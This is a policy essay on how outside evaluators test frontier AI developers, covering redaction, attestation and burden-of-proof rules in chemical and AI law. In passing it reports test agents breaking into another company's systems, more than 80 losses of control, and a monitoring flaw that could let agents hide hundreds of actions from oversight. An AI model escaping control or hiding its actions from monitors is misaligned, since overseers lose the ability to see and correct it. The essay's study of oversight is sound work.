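Court orders usually come after something has gone wrong. Evaluators want access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the developer is still using it internally. Apollo points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident came from a much earlier stage of development than outside testers normally see.

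An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

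The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But the details a company regards as valuable property may be the same ones that reveal how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fairly describe all its discussions. It said its existing evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's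 consent, so its reporting didn't rely only on unnamed sources, who can misjudge a negotiation.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, where access is close to an employee's.

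On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the best documented, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Who chooses the questions | METR | Apollo, within agreed claims, models and periods |
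| What they can examine | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and intermediate versions, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Whom they can interview | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to speak to METR as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but never merely because a finding is unfavourable |
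| Can they describe redactions? | Yes, and say whether they think them justified | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |
| Who publishes | METR, without prior approval | Apollo, in two reports |

The descriptions of METR's terms come from UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The descriptions of Apollo's terms come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from Apollo's own statements, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

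Both evaluators can publish criticism and acknowledge that they didn't see everything. They differ most in what they can look for. If a METR researcher at Anthropic finds an odd entry in one system, she can trace it in another and ask whoever wrote it. An Apollo researcher at OpenAI may find that the agreement doesn't cover the next system or the person who understands it. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Unlike a redaction, which keeps material only from the public, these exceptions keep it from the evaluator too.

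OpenAI said METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI had also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce would look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to assess alignment after training.

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI called its researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's assessments, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI may build safer models because of it, but the records agency would learn less from work done for the developer than from a report to the public.

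### Apollo's attestation rule

Interviews are often the quickest way to learn how a company really works, but they are difficult to publish because an engineer may misremember or speak about something outside her own job. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms that it is true) or Apollo establishes it independently.

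Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days in August. The rule allows three outcomes:

- OpenAI attests that this happened, and Apollo publishes it.
- OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds a two-day gap in the monitor's logs and publishes that.
- OpenAI declines and Apollo can't confirm the story. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

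An attestation puts the company on record, so it is more useful to readers than an anonymous remark from one engineer. If it later proves false, nobody can blame a confused employee. But OpenAI can keep out an unfavourable statement for which no other evidence exists. Readers would know that something was missing, but might not know whether it concerned a two-day gap or a two-month one.

A refusal to attest is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it first appears, because the company might refuse because the engineer was right, because she was wrong or because it hadn't checked. It is reasonable to count a refusal against OpenAI mainly when the company could easily have checked the statement and gave no reason for refusing. Apollo could help readers by reporting whether OpenAI gave a reason.

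### Criticisms of the arrangements

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the November agreements fall well short of that promise. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they can speak to. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

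Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, but he thinks the four assessors are credible and credits the company for inviting them without being forced to. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

OpenAI says the assessors get some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. It describes the agreements as a first phase, with further embedded work to follow. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selecting interviewees. A company that wanted to hide a fault in its monitoring could leave the person who knew about it off the interview list. Apollo can ask for that person by name, but only if it knows whom to name.

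By December the assessors were complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce said its own access wasn't comparable to an employee's. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite conclusion. If so, the right verdict on its four claims about subversion would be "not established", and OpenAI couldn't fairly say the pilot supported them.

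Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of inspectors with decades of experience to draw on. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand, another security specialist quoted in the article, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week.

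Whether six people are enough depends on what they are trying to find out. Checking the records developer's claim by reading 30,000 randomly chosen task logs, at two minutes per log, would take 1,000 hours. That is about 167 hours each, or a little over four weeks of full-time work. The same six people couldn't review everything a frontier laboratory does in four weeks, or even in a year. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer, which suits a small team much better than a general inspection would. But this works only if the claims cover what outsiders are worried about and the evaluator can pick the sample.

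Accenture was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture would therefore fail a condition that a group of evaluators had set out in an open letter, which argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

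Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting. It was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. The developer would not pay these evaluators, but they could do only the work that donors will support. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. OpenAI agreed to contribute the computing power for Apollo's tests. This may be unavoidable when the tests need OpenAI's unreleased models, but it lets OpenAI decide how many tests Apollo can run.

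A reader can still learn from an evaluator with a conflict of interest. If Accenture criticised Anthropic, the criticism would deserve attention because Accenture would be risking its own business. Its praise would be weaker evidence, since it might have praised a worse safety programme too.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Access to staff does little for outsiders if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

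The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. The company's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI fired all three a week later. It told the newspaper that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it hadn't punished them for raising safety concerns.

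The researchers deny this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but wouldn't say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies ever sharing company secrets and invited OpenAI to put any specific concern in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

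Nobody outside can tell from this who is right. The disappearing messages might have shown whether the researchers shared anything secret, but many people use that setting out of habit, so its use is weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI has evidence that it hasn't published. It may not be able to describe a leaked design in public without leaking it again, but it could still have told the three researchers privately what it thought they had done. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most of the outside commentators he follows believe the researchers, but those commentators had no more access to the phones or the investigation than anybody else.

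Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for withdrawing from METR. OpenAI denied this, and its November agreement with METR supports the denial, though it doesn't show the reason for the dismissals.

Whatever the real reason three people lost their jobs, the effect on other employees matters to anyone reading an evaluator's report. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid of having their phones searched for messages to outsiders. He is an interested party, but the fear is easy to believe when staff haven't learned exactly which conversation wasn't allowed. An engineer with that fear will probably answer the evaluator's question and volunteer nothing else. Anthropic's policy of telling staff to treat METR like colleagues should reduce this problem, and a published rule about which subjects are off limits would reduce it further. A list of approved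 interviewees protects the people on it but may make everyone else more reluctant to speak.

### Reading a finding whose evidence is redacted

When an evaluator can't publish its evidence, readers can't retrace its reasoning. They have to decide whether to take its word, based on how competent and independent it is and how much it saw. Evaluators can make this easier by saying which conclusions depend on non-public evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR tried to mark every place where it had relied on such evidence. The evidence included Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the report's public version.

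METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, goes further. It states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text says otherwise. A reader who trusts METR therefore has little reason to worry about most of the redactions.

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, from which the company could redact sensitive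 information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had redacted anything. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The unfavourable findings in that summary are still credible, since OpenAI had strong reason to dispute them if they were wrong. But a reader can infer very little from the fact that the summary mentions no other problems.

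| What happened to the evidence | How to read the finding |
|---|---|
| The evaluator saw it, and says the redacted part didn't affect the conclusion | Almost as strong as a finding with published evidence, if the evaluator is trustworthy |
| The evaluator saw it, and says the conclusion depends on it | The conclusion rests on the evaluator's word |
| The developer kept it from the evaluator, who says so | The finding doesn't cover whatever the evidence would have shown |
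| The evaluator can't say whether anything is missing | Problems in the report count, but their absence counts for little |

The right to mention a redaction can change the records agency's decision. Suppose the agency is 80% sure of the developer's claim, based on other evidence, before an evaluator investigates. If the claim is false, the evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a serious problem, and the developer redacts half of such findings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that if the claim is true, the evaluator finds no problems and the developer redacts nothing.

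If the evaluator can mention redactions, every true claim but only 20% of false ones would produce a report with no problems and no redaction notice. Such a report would raise the agency's confidence to about 95%. If the evaluator cannot mention redactions, the 40% of false claims with a hidden problem would produce the same clean-looking report, bringing the total to 60% of false claims. The agency's confidence would then reach only about 87%, below the 90% it needs.

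Developers with good evidence also ask for redactions, so a redaction notice doesn't prove that the hidden material was damaging. The agency should look at the stated reason and what the evaluator says about it. Blacking out a diagram of the model's architecture in a report on the records agent would hardly affect a claim about altered files. But if the report blacked out the number of alterations the monitor had missed, the agency should treat that part of the claim as unproven, even if the evaluator's overall verdict was favourable.

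## How laws have assigned the burden

METR and Apollo saw only what Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show them. A law can make a company produce evidence without its consent, and legislators have required this of other industries for decades. Chemical regulation offers the longest comparison, because the United States and the European Union chose nearly opposite starting rules for the same products.

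### Chemicals: sell first or test first

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 came close to a default-and-challenge rule. Chemicals already on the market could stay there unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that they posed an "unreasonable risk". A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA, but could start selling it after 90 days if the agency did nothing. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 review by the Government Accountability Office, found that companies didn't have to test a new chemical unless EPA had issued a rule requiring it, and that they generally didn't test voluntarily.

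Before EPA could order tests of an existing chemical, it had to find that they were warranted, based on evidence of risk or of large-scale production and exposure. By GAO's count, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200, or about 0.3%, of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when its reviews began in 1979. People who sue over AI systems face much the same problem, because they need evidence about a system to obtain more of it.

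EPA restricted even fewer chemicals. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that it had restricted five of the roughly 82,000 in the inventory, and GAO still counted five in 2013. EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the legal standard for showing unreasonable risk was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying to restrict chemicals.

Perhaps only five chemicals needed restricting, but nobody could tell without more test data. Asbestos is a clearer case because scientists already knew that it causes lung cancer. EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses of it, but a federal appeals court vacated the rule in 1991 because, as GAO reports, it lacked "substantial evidence". TSCA also required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate remedy, and the court wasn't satisfied that it had, so more data on the dangers of asbestos probably wouldn't have saved the rule.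 EPA lost because of the standard of proof as well as the burden of proof.

EPA filled only part of the gap with a voluntary programme to collect data on chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. GAO found more than 200 of these chemicals for which the industry hadn't agreed to supply test data. EPA couldn't tell whether the companies were hiding something or just didn't want to pay.

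The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, is closer to a prior-grounding rule. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, with safety data, before selling it. For listed substances of "very high concern", companies also need authorisation, which GAO says generally requires them to demonstrate that they can adequately control the risks. For everything else, an authority that wants a restriction must show that the risk is unacceptable. REACH therefore puts the burden of production on companies across most of the market, but gives them the burden of persuasion only for the listed substances.

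By 2018, the last deadline for existing substances, companies had registered more than 20,000. By 2022, 59 substances were on the list of those needing authorisation. These figures are far larger than TSCA's 200 and five, but they don't measure quite the same things. A company can register a substance using old data or data on a similar substance, and the EU's chemicals agency has often found safety information missing from the files it checked. We also can't tell from the number of restrictions how many illnesses either law prevented.

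The stricter rule was also slow and expensive. Companies had up to 11 years to register existing substances, so many stayed on sale without the required data until 2018. In 2003 the European Commission forecast direct costs to the industry of about 2.3 billion euros for some 30,000 substances, or roughly 77,000 euros each, and industry groups predicted much larger losses. A company can easily absorb that cost for a bulk chemical but might stop selling a minor one.

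Congress reformed TSCA in 2016. It didn't copy REACH, but it removed several of the obstacles that EPA had faced.

| | Selling a new chemical | Getting tests of an existing chemical | Restricting an existing chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | Allowed after 90 days unless EPA acts | EPA needs evidence of risk or wide exposure, then has to issue a rule | EPA must show unreasonable risk, weigh the costs and choose the least burdensome remedy |
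| TSCA, since 2016 | EPA must first make a finding about its risk | EPA can order tests when it needs them to assess the risk | EPA must show unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost |
| REACH | The company must first register it with safety data | The company must supply data to register it | An authority must show unacceptable risk, but for listed substances of very high concern the company must justify continued use |

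In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States. Chemical companies complain that EPA now often misses its 90-day deadline for new chemicals, causing delays that hurt them more than they used to because companies now have to wait for the agency's finding.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the burden of proof, since the two systems also differ in budgets, courts and politics. But TSCA's record is strong evidence against requiring a regulator both to prove danger and to have evidence of danger before it can order tests.

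### The AI Act's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids that combination with a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion the law accepts until the other party disproves it. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model with those capabilities counts as posing systemic risk.

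Engineers often estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument well. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must take on extra duties, including testing the model adversarially, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must make the case itself.

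A developer knows roughly how much computation it used, so this presumption makes the better-informed party speak first. The duties apply without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. At the records agency, a small model with permission to delete deeds could do more damage than a huge one that can only read them. The presumption also doesn't decide whether anyone may rely on the model. Even if a developer accepted the classification, carried out its duties and sold the model, the agency would still have to judge the claim of 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks.

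### What a claimant does under the Product Liability Directive

People already harmed by an AI system need a different kind of help with evidence. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software as well as physical goods. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

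The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The records agency therefore couldn't use it to recover its 1.8 million dollars. But suppose the same developer sells a home version of the agent, and it deletes a customer's scanned family papers. To get compensation for the cost of restoring them, she would go through the following steps:

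1. **Make the claim plausible.** Under Article 9, she needs enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A record of her instructions and the missing folder might be enough.
2. **Ask for the developer's evidence.** The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require a clear presentation, so that she doesn't receive a million lines of unexplained logs.
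3. **Prove the case if she can.** Article 10 leaves her to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.
4. **Use a presumption if one applies.** The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her loss if such defects typically cause such losses.
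5. **Ask for a lower standard.** If proof is still excessively difficult despite the disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.
6. **Answer the developer's rebuttal.** The developer can contest any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving, for example, that the state of scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover.

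The first two steps avoid the circular demands for evidence that defeated so many defendants who asked for TrueAllele's code. The claimant can see the logs without first showing what is in them. Simply demanding proof still wouldn't be enough, because she would first need a plausible claim of her own.

The fifth step could matter most in AI cases. The preamble to the *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) notes that national standards of proof often require a high degree of probability. Suppose a court would normally want to be 90% sure, and the claimant's evidence makes a defect 60% probable. If the court reads "likely" as more likely than not, she now wins on this point unless the developer rebuts the presumption. She also doesn't need to explain how the AI system works to show that her difficulties are excessive. The preamble describes this as easing the claimant's burden without reversing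 it. This is formally accurate, since she still has to establish something, but in a hard case the developer will have to do much of the proving.

The presumption against a developer that fails to disclose evidence is an adverse inference written into law, so judges no longer have to decide how suspicious the failure is. The presumption works less well against a developer that never kept the evidence, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The preamble partly closes this gap by presuming a product defective if it lacks a legally required means of logging. Where no law required logs, a developer might still benefit from having none.

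How the directive works will also depend on national legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (summer 2026) counted three member states that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". This might help claimants there, but it could conflict with the directive, which generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

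The Product Liability Directive leaves claims that somebody was at fault largely to national law. The AI Liability Directive would have set common EU rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for such claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The records agency would therefore have to rely on its contract and national law to get its money back.

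### Publication and audits in California and Illinois

American states have mostly required developers to publish information. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a duty the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (2025), large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and employees who report serious risks get legal protection. Legislators had removed several testing and safety requirements from the bill, itself a pared-down version of one the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer can therefore release a model in California without first persuading any official that it is safe, though it must follow its own framework.

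In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It has similar publication rules, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits as well. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

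The annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. This is useful, but the audit doesn't assess whether the framework was good. If the records developer's framework had no rule about altering files, the agent could alter thousands of them and the developer could still pass.

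The Illinois law also gives developers considerable control over what the state sees. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials, but the developer may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted version, and neither has an explicit right to the full one. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits, and it must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Officials could perhaps obtain the full report through an investigation, but they would need a reason to open one.

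In chemicals regulation, GAO found that EPA had not routinely challenged companies' claims that their data were confidential, so nobody knew how many of the claims were justified. Illinois officials could end up in the same position if they accept every redaction. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger because METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

California's SB 813 shows how much a few words about burdens can matter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. It sets up a system for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Earlier drafts would have given certified developers an advantage in court, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

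- **The first draft on AI** made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage. A defendant has to prove an affirmative defence, but it can then win even if the plaintiff's account is correct.
- **A later draft** created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care.
- **The enacted law** contains neither. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

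SB 813 therefore does not give certified developers a presumption in court. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers also need not undergo an audit to develop or deploy an AI system in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

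The presumption in the later draft would have changed less than it seems to, because a plaintiff who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It would mainly have given the certificate a fixed weight, however little the auditor had seen, and left the plaintiff to overcome it with evidence she might not be able to get. Under the enacted law, a court can ask how much access the auditor had and who paid for the work. Who paid will matter because SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge the developer it assesses market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result.

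The year before, California had also removed a defence in civil actions against AI developers and users, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). They can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the AI system caused the harm autonomously, though the plaintiff must still prove her case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is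 a public nuisance. IBTimes UK reports that the state bases the nuisance claim on the argument that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would continue to work with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

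If other laboratories have the same problem, that could help OpenAI argue that nobody knew how to do much better, but its safeguards could still have been inadequate. The improvements since July matter mainly for deciding whether a court needs to order further changes, not whether the testing endangered the public enough before July to be a nuisance.

California has the burden of proving its claims, and its complaint refers to the difficulty of doing so from outside the company. According to the Associated Press, the complaint alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". An attorney general has investigative powers that an ordinary challenger lacks. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, a month before it sued, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from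 what OpenAI told that office. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) had already announced a subpoena over the company's alleged lack of oversight and safeguards.

Even a state may have to sue before it has much evidence. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence and product liability. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they have reason to believe but can't yet prove. Courts let such cases begin so that the plaintiff can demand the evidence, much as the EU directive does with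 its plausibility test.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading statement to each customer could produce a far larger sum. An order to change OpenAI's practices might matter more than the money, because it could impose safeguards that no statute currently requires.

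### The case for leaving the burden on regulators

Supporters of a lighter rule first point to what society loses when useful systems arrive late. If the developer's claim in the records case has a 95% chance of being true, the agency and the developer together gain an average of 142,500 dollars when the evidence comes first and 100,000 dollars when the agency relies on the agent without it. The average loss from delay would therefore have to exceed 42,500 dollars for the lighter rule to be better.

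A delay would reduce that advantage. If waiting for the evidence used up more than about 22% of the benefits, society would do better to let the agency go ahead without it. At a 98% chance, the evidence costs more than the losses it prevents, even without a delay. So the innovation argument can succeed, but only if nearly all systems are good or checking them is slow. Neither condition is a reason for a legislator to let developers withhold evidence they already have, since handing it over takes little time.

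Developers also argue that wide use makes society safer. The Los Angeles Times quotes an earlier statement in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for general use without stopping people from driving. The comparison supports learning from experience, but car crashes were easy to see, and the police and insurers recorded them. After the July attack, by contrast, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Society can learn from AI accidents only if developers have to report them.

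The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. About half was linked to just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the figure is better evidence of what a state might lose by driving away its largest developers than of how rules affect new ones.

Small firms have a separate complaint, because a fixed cost weighs more on a company with few sales. A small chemical producer could face that problem under REACH. The complaint is weaker against the American AI laws, since the Illinois audits apply only above $500 million in revenue and SB 53 uses the same figure to define a large developer. The EU's Product Liability Directive does apply to small firms, but it lets a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software agree not to seek compensation from that firm. The injured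 person can still claim against either company. A start-up that builds a records agent on another company's frontier model could benefit from stricter rules for large developers, because it would get evidence about the model that it couldn't afford to produce.

The burden of proof is hardest to assign for harms that nobody has yet seen. A developer can't prove that its model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a law that demanded such proof would in effect ban the model. A regulator can't prove that such a harm is coming either, though it is reasonable to want some evidence of danger before forbidding a product. The Product Liability Directive relies on compensation after the harm, which would be little use after a catastrophe. The American laws take a middle course by requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks and report on them, but not to prove that the risks are absent.

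The incidents of 2026 have also made some of these harms less speculative. Since July, regulators who worry that test agents might break into another company's systems have been able to cite an actual case, although one intrusion doesn't show that the same agents could cause a catastrophe.

A legislator who accepts the innovation argument can still separate the burden of proof from the burden of producing evidence. The law could require the regulator to prove that a system is too dangerous before restricting it, and require the developer to test the system and hand over the results on request. EPA needed a similar power to obtain evidence about existing chemicals from the beginning, but Congress took forty years to grant it.

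## Deciding when the judge cannot check the evidence

A regulator that can demand test results may still not understand them. Purchasing officials, judges and members of the public usually know less about an AI system than either its developer or its challengers do, and they rarely have time to catch up. They can try to settle the technical question themselves or work out which side is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the first option as extremely unpromising, because experts have training that laypeople lack.

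### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- third parties' opinions of the two experts, including formal credentials
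- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Some of these are much less useful when one expert is the developer and the other can't see the developer's evidence.

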